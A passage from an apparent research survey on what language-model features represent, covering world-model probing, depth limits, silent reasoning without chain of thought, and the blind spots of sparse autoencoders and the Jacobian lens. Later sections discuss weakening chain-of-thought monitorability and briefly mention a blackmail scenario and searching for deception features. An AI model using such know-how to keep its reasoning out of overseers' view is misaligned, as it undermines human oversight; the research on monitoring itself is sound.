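The objection also depends on how a model was trained. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, the reward for a particular answer depends on what the code does when it runs, not on anyone's opinion of it. People still choose the tests, so their beliefs have some influence. This kind of training gives a better case for functions that involve something outside text, though the model may track the behaviour of programs rather than cities.

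Others take positions in between. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, asks what the model as a whole represents, as one might ask of a scientific model. Ruyant argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic output, which its makers construct, and does not represent the world directly.

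### Are SAE features only features of text?

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer raised a related objection to sparse autoencoders. The writer argued that anything important in the world leaves many scattered traces in text, and that each trace has its own small effect on the network. On this view, there is no reason for these effects to be concentrated in one place, so the model may behave as if it had a concept of the thing, but no feature inside it would correspond to the thing itself.

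A commenter asked how this fitted with the abstract features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The writer answered that those are abstract features of words and text, which is not the same as features of reality. To explain the difference, the writer separated four things one might represent about kings:

- the word "king" and other symbols for kings
- the physical person
- the conflict between farmers and bandits that, in the writer's view, gave rise to kings
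- everything a king does to a kingdom

The writer expected models to represent the symbols, doubted that they represent the physical person, and was sure that they do not represent a king's whole effect on a kingdom. The writer thought models might represent farmers and bandits, but only as disconnected events that imply nothing about kings.

Several commenters defended interpretability. One pointed out that researchers can study a concept that is not stored in one place, just as neuroscientists can study memories without finding each one in a single cell. Another argued that training should push related inferences to share one feature, because many partial copies would be wasteful. A third said that removing a gender feature changes which pronouns a model predicts, and suggested that a large model might use the same concept for facts about eggs and sperm.

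Some evidence goes against the claim about scattered marks. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in the J-space, the answers to several questions changed, so those inferences share something. Similar swaps failed for numbers, so we can't assume that every concept is unified in this way.

The claim about reality is harder to assess. The commenters' replies do not refute it, because a shared feature for France could still be a feature of texts about France. But the writer sets a very high standard. Few people could derive a king's whole effect on a kingdom from their concept of a king, and we would normally still say they are thinking about kings. One commenter made a similar point about people who fail to keep all the implications of their beliefs in mind.

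### Board states and maps

Researchers often say a model has a "world model" if its internal states reproduce the structure of some part of the world. The standard early example is Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein recount how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

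A powerful probe might have worked out the Othello board from a record of the moves. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations that encoded a disc. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found a simpler encoding, with directions that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move.

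Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as a case where pre-training produced a state with world-involving content. But in Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a state that tracks the board is also a perfect summary of the text so far. Like the belief-state experiments, this experiment shows that the model computes a hidden state, but it can't show whether that state is about the game or only about the list of moves.

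Suppose a scorekeeper writes down the wrong square, and the model's internal state matches the board implied by the list of moves. The model has misrepresented the game if the state's function is to track the game, but it has made no error if the function is to summarise the list. Intervening on the activations would give the same result either way. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, since they make some moves "grammatical" and others not, so success at Othello may not show that a model can represent physical processes.

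Maps of real places avoid part of this problem, because a city's name does not determine its location. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events. The probes worked well on places that were not in their training data, the same directions worked for cities and landmarks, and the results were similar when the prompt changed. The models must have learned the locations from text.

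A language model that appears to contain a map may represent only the statistics of place names, not geography as such. Those statistics already resemble a map because writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. Similarly, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that modestly resembles human colour perception, but people's use of colour words could have a similar structure.

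Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) on GPT-3, an early text-only model. Given a few examples that paired names for shades of red with the numbers a computer uses to display them, GPT-3 could predict the numbers for shades of blue. It also learned directions in small grids from a few examples, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual words no longer fitted. Recall of memorised pairs would not explain its success on the rotated grids.

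Goldstein and Levinstein use such results to argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for mental representation. On their account, the models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise from a selection process. They answer the objection that text-only models have no senses by arguing that a capable system can form hypotheses about what produced its text, just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

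This is a good case against the view that language models represent nothing, but a weaker case that they represent the world. Some of the evidence for the different conditions comes from different systems, including Othello-GPT for causal effects and GPT-3 for structure, so it does not show that any one state in a chatbot meets them all. The argument about selection also shows only that weights have the function of reducing the training loss, and in pre-training that loss measures how well the model predicts text, as the sceptics point out.

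### Are the world models coherent?

Later studies asked whether the internal models hold together. Goldstein and Levinstein describe tests by Vafa and colleagues (2024) that draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. The theorem treats two histories $s$ and $s'$ as leading to the same state if exactly the same continuations $w$ are possible after each:

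$$s\sim s'\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \{w: sw\text{ is valid}\}=\{w: s'w\text{ is valid}\}$$

A coherent model of a city should continue two routes in the same way if they end at the same corner, and should distinguish routes that end at different corners. Checking only the next move can miss a failure. Two corners might both allow a left turn but lead to different streets after it, so a model that confuses them could still make a legal turn.

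Vafa and colleagues tested models on games, navigation and logic puzzles. Models that did well on the older tests varied in how coherent they were, and the results for city maps were poor. Teoh and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their taxi experiment, between making legal turns and treating equivalent routes alike.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite work suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules that apply to particular board positions, rather than a few general principles. The rules still operate on a representation of the board, so this finding suggests that the model's reasoning about the board is limited, but does not show that the representation is absent.

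Incoherence is a reason to doubt that a model has a single accurate map, but not a reason to think that the map is about text. People also have muddled mental maps of cities they know, such as Manhattan, and those maps are still about the cities. Conversely, a perfect record of which routes appear in text could pass the coherence tests, which measure how much structure the model has recovered but not what that structure represents.

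### Separating geography from word statistics

Williams proposes a way to make progress on that question. A structural correspondence is a mapping $f$ from internal states to things outside the model that preserves a pattern of relations:

$$R(a,b)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S(f(a),f(b))$$

Here $R$ could be "lies further along this direction in activation space" and $S$ could be "happened later". Such mappings are easy to find, so a mapping alone cannot establish what a representation is about. In Williams's example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent asteroids.

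The system must also exploit the correspondence, which Williams divides into two requirements. Later processing must respond to the internal relation, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches its counterpart outside the system. For the first requirement, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2024) on capital cities. They extracted the vector that a model adds when it moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it in other contexts. This often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model therefore seems to use the relation between the vectors for countries and capitals, at least sometimes.

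To test the second requirement, a researcher needs cases where the world and the text differ. Canberra and Abuja are the capitals of Australia and Nigeria, but Sydney and Lagos probably appear more often with those countries' names. Williams suggests adjusting the activations to match the true capitals more closely, then separately adjusting them to match the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. If the match with the true capitals matters more to performance, the model is exploiting real geography.

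Even a model trained only to predict text could have features about the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first retrieve the right capital and then give a wrong one. Its intermediate states need not represent what it is trained to predict, which weakens the inference that a model trained on word statistics represents only word statistics.

In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing a city's activation away from its correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing it towards them helped slightly. Williams sees two gaps in the experiment. It did not test whether the directions correspond to word statistics instead, and it scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only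 to predict text. The result shows that the spatial directions affect the models' answers, but a direction that encodes which names occur together might affect them in the same way.

### What experiments cannot decide

Experiments can show whether a feature responds to different descriptions of the same thing, whether the model uses it, and whether the model's success depends more on matching geography or word statistics. Even all these results together would not settle what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków before most people have heard the news, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer is now wrong if the model's task is to state the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so measuring its activations could not show which description of its task is correct.

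Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks that what a model's features are about depends on its training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of this view. If an untrained model's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a trained chatbot, its features would refer to nothing, because they would have no history of selection. Yet the model would give the same answers as the chatbot, and every probe, patch and steering experiment would give the same results. A philosopher who thinks content depends only on present structure and use would disagree, and testing the models could not settle the dispute.

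The same reliance on history explains why adding a camera or a robot body may not help make a model's features about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, represents anything beyond the match. Connecting a language model to a robot does not change its features if the robot's successes and failures never feed back into the model's training. In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they point to newer robot models whose training connects perception and action to success. They also raise the possibility that a model's content is about the world but does not line up with human concepts. A feature we label "Baghdad" might then track something real for which we have no word, and both "the city" and "the use of the name" would be wrong descriptions.

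*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without having representations directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, a feature that represented only human beliefs about Baghdad could still help a model plan a journey there. It would cause errors where those beliefs were false, and a researcher can test for such errors without first choosing a theory of content.

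## What limits how far representations can reach?

When researchers look inside a model for a plan or an abstract concept and find nothing, either the model lacks it or the tools failed to detect it. Some limits come from the model, which has a fixed number of layers and seems to hold only a few unrelated ideas at a time in a form it can reason with. Other apparent limits may come from the tools. For example, the linear probes that failed to detect future words more than about eight tokens ahead could find only information that a linear map can extract.

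### Steps that have to happen in order

A layer can use only what the layers before it have computed, so a result that first appears in the output of layer 16 is available to layer 17 and above, but never to layer 14. If a task has $k$ steps that each need the previous result, and step $i$ finishes at layer $\ell_i$, then in a model with $L$ layers

$$\ell_1<\ell_2<\dots<\ell_k\le L$$

A model can fail at a multi-step problem even with many layers left, because it may have learned to do each step only at certain depths. For example, a 24-layer model might look up how many legs an animal has only in layers 10 to 14. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it reaches "spider" by layer 8, and layers 10 to 14 supply the answer. If the clue is instead "the animal that Athena turned Arachne into", the model first has to recall the myth, and it reaches "spider" only at layer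 16. The layers that look up legs have already run, so the model might guess "four", which is right for many animals. Yet it could answer correctly if asked separately what Arachne became and how many legs a spider has.

Adding filler text before the answer would not fix this. Layers 10 to 14 run again at each new position, but they can read only what earlier positions held up to layer 13, before "spider" appeared. Filler lets the model do more work in parallel without allowing a longer chain of steps.

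A model can sometimes follow a chain in fewer layers than the chain has links. To follow eight links in a list, it could find every item's successor in one layer, combine these into jumps of two places in the next, then four, then eight. That takes four layers instead of eight, but only because the model can compute all the jumps before determining which ones are needed. It could also learn the same fact a second time in later layers, which would use some of its capacity.

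The arithmetic example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests how much depth a short chain of steps uses. For "(4+17)*2+7", 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout about 71% of the way through Claude Opus 4.5's layers. The next result, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. All three numbers had been rising in the rankings together since the early middle layers, so the steps probably overlapped. Still, because 49 reached the top so late, a longer expression of this kind might not fit in the model's depth.

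### How much models can do without writing

Two-hop questions are no longer a hard test for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, answered nearly all of the 50 used in the J-lens experiments without writing any steps first. More recent measurements suggest that this ability grows as pretraining improves. They use perplexity, which converts the average next-token loss into a number of equally likely options:

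$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

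draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and silent reasoning. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, an internal OpenAI model can, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (uncertainty range 15 to 50 minutes). This figure is second-hand, and it measures human time rather than the number of dependent steps. A model that recalls something a person would have to work out can do many minutes' worth of human work without a longer internal chain. Perplexity also improves with model size, data and training methods together, so the correlation does not show which of them extends silent reasoning.

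A looped transformer, or model with recurrent depth, directly changes the depth limit by sending its activations through the same block of layers more than once before it writes a token. In the Arachne example, "spider" would appear at layer 16 of the first pass, and layers 10 to 14 could use it in the second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly works this way. According to Barlark's summary, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark of reasoning without written steps, as one would expect if looping helps.

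However, the gain in depth seems modest so far. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If each step needs as many layers as before, the longest possible chain of steps has at most doubled. Any larger improvement since GPT-4 would have to come from better use of the layers, such as faster recall or more work in parallel.

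Looping may also have little to do with how much models write. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that stronger models write shorter chains of thought because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Raschka points out that within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This is compatible with the claim that looping improves silent reasoning, since a model that can do more reasoning without writing could still write for other reasons.

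### Twenty-five vectors are not twenty-five ideas

Even with enough layers, a model may be unable to keep everything it needs available at once. To measure how much the J-space holds, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until another one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

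The J-space part of a concept's representation had most of the causal effect in the swapping experiments, despite its small share of the variance. Also, 25 active vectors can represent far fewer than 25 ideas. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

The researchers therefore tested capacity with lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present at a comma if it ranked in the top 25 of the readout at any middle layer.

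| List | Words present in the readout |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words | About six of the words read so far, however long the list |
| Unrelated words, counted at a single layer | One or two |
| Words from one category | Nearly all 80 within the first few items, including words not yet read |

A list of animals probably fills the readout because the model represents the category, which also brings in the individual names. When colours followed eight animals, a single colour displaced most of the animals from the readout. In lists made of 20-word blocks, words stayed in the readout until the category changed, so the new topic, rather than the passage of time, displaced them.

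How much the model can hold at once also seems to depend on its task. It could think about two concepts while copying text, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while thinking about another concept. A word that drops out of the readout remains in the prompt, where attention can retrieve it, so the limit applies to what the model has ready for use at one moment, not to what it can remember. These figures describe only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they can't show whether larger models hold more.

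A model can also form a representation and then fail to use it. Lepori and colleagues found in 2026 that language models struggle to use representations learned in context (from the prompt rather than from training). Suppose a prompt describes an invented family, and the model's activations come to encode who is related to whom. A probe could recover the family tree accurately from those activations while the model still gave wrong answers about it. More layers would not necessarily help, because the later layers may never have learned to use a representation that the model has just formed.

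### Writing as a way around the limits

A model can escape the depth limit by writing a result down. Once it has written "The animal is a spider", the word enters the next pass at the first layer, and layers 10 to 14 can look up the legs. If the model writes $n$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain grows from $L$ layers to

$$L(n+1)$$

An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens before answering can apply 8,080 layers in sequence. However, only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The model therefore has to reduce a rich internal state to a few words. Later layers can still read the earlier activations directly, but the early layers get only the text.

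Writing also eases the limit on how much a model can hold at once. This fits the result that removing J-space contents hurt performance on mathematics much less when the model wrote out its working.

A method that examines one forward pass at a time can miss part of such a process. Suppose an agent infers that a backup may be incomplete and writes "Check the backup before deleting anything". Several hundred tokens later, it reads the note and checks. A researcher examining that later step might find only features that respond to the words of the note, which look proximal on any input-side measure. Yet the agent is carrying out a plan it formed much earlier, which still affects its behavior because the agent wrote it down. Researchers can test for this by editing the note and leaving the earlier text unchanged. If the agent then skips the check, the plan depended on the note.

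An agent that keeps notes may plan far ahead even if its activations represent only a short planning horizon. But the text a model writes doesn't contain everything, especially as models learn to do more in a single pass. The OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable, though they call their measures imperfect proxies. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. This makes it more important for tools that examine a model's internals to find what the text leaves out.

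### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The J-lens reads out only single tokens, but it can sometimes reveal a concept whose name is longer than one token. In the blackmail scenario, the readout included "black", the first token of "blackmail", which a reader can complete from the context. A concept that takes a sentence to describe may leave no recognisable fragment.

Indirect evidence suggests that the lens misses part of what it is meant to capture. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP layer amplifies different directions. The middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which suggests that these vectors have a special role in the model's weights. But the first of those layers amplified the SAE features most closely aligned with the J-space even more. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions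 the model uses, because they don't have to correspond to single tokens.

A concept that has its own token can, like the line lengths, be absent from the readout until someone asks about it. When the model continued a passage that needed an adjective next, it correctly wrote "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

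Better tools have reduced the vocabulary problem somewhat. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to extend the lens to words and phrases of several tokens, and the Chinese tokens in Qwen's readouts suggest that a richer vocabulary reveals more. But someone has to choose which phrases to include, whereas the ordinary lens comes with a ready-made list of tokens.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

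SAEs don't depend on a vocabulary, but they are less reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one so as to maximise the total similarity of their directions:

$$\max_{P}\sum_j\cos\big(d_j,\,d^{\text{ref}}_{P(j)}\big)$$

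Here $d_j$ is a feature's direction and $P$ matches each feature to a different one in the reference. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. But the smaller runs preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as the reference did. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction even though most of its features would differ in another run.

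More data helps but may not remove the problem, because changing only the random seed also changes the features. However, studies that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that the features still spanned similar spaces.

A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose one dictionary has features along two directions at right angles, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and another has

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2}$$

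Both pairs span the same plane, but every feature in one has an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each feature in the other, so a strict comparison would find no matches. If texts usually involve either $e_1$ or $e_2$ alone, the sparsity penalty favours the first pair because that pair needs only one feature per text. If the two nearly always occur together in varying amounts, the penalty gives less reason to choose one pair over the other.

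If a researcher finds a feature that seems to represent a goal in one dictionary but no matching feature in a second, the feature may still be real, because the second dictionary could capture the same information in a different combination of features. A more careful test would check whether the same group of directions appears in several dictionaries and whether intervening on the whole group changes the model's behaviour.

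### When a feature's meaning is clear but its role is not

Even the simplest features can differ in how much they affect a model's output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to a single token, where there is little doubt about what each feature represents. Removing these features significantly lowered the model's score for the token in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and sparse autoencoder they tested, but the size of the drop depended on the type of word.

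| Type of token | Average change in score | Features whose removal changed the score by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.52 | 58% |
| Function words, such as "the" | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.07 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.06 | 13% |

If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 0.52 lowers the odds of writing the token by about 41%, while a drop of 0.06 lowers them by 6%. The effect of removing a feature also depended on its layer. Removing one from an early layer disrupted the layers after it, while removing one from a late layer changed the output directly.

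The choice of SAE made a larger difference than the size of the model. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the affected token recovered to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other parts of the network made up for the loss. Features from the other collections were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that this is due to how the SAEs were trained, because a difference in activation function alone did not explain the pattern.

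They expect comparisons of more complex features to be at least as unstable, which is plausible, but they did not test it. If so, removing a "deception" feature from one dictionary and finding no effect would provide little evidence about whether the model uses a representation of deception.

Larger models may have fewer features tied to single words. In SAEs with the same number of features per layer, the share of single-word features fell from 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. But this compares only two models, and the larger one could have just as many single-word representations that its SAE doesn't separate into individual features.

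### Could a concept be too spread out to find?

An abstract concept might have no direction of its own and instead leave a faint trace along many. Suppose it shifts the activation along each of $m$ independent directions by $\delta$ standard deviations. If texts with and without the concept are equally common and the variation follows a bell curve, the best possible linear probe is right with probability

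$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt m}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta=0.1$, a single direction gives 52% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. A hundred directions give 69%, and 2,500 give over 99%. No single feature would look as if it had anything to do with the concept, but a probe that combined them all could detect it almost perfectly.

The probe would need labelled examples, so a researcher would already have to suspect that the concept was there. It might also detect something that merely accompanies the concept, a weakness that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses. SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but they are poorly suited to faint, widely spread ones, because the sparsity penalty tends to remove small contributions. Both methods could therefore miss a concept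 that is unexpected and widely spread. That might be why no shared vector for "next" was found, or the model might have no such concept.

Sharkey and colleagues give an example of an unexpected representation. People add numbers on a clock face by carrying, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. A small transformer learned to do a similar task using a Fourier transform, which represents the numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only after reverse-engineering the network. A probe for a "carry" would have tested for a step the model did not need to represent.

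Concepts can also be spread over positions. A model reading a circular argument might represent each claim where it occurs and compare the claims only when someone asks whether the argument is sound. Until then, no single position has to represent the circularity. Standard SAEs and the J-lens read one position at a time, so even a very large dictionary could miss the circularity. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs to keep some features steady across neighbouring tokens. This helps with a topic that lasts for a whole passage, but not necessarily with a relation between two distant sentences.

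Researchers can measure these blind spots only where they know what there is to find. Jerpelea's planted variable, the ring of eight directions, is one such case because the researcher chose it and knows its value at every token. If a probe finds the variable but an SAE trained without that knowledge does not, the failure is due to the SAE.
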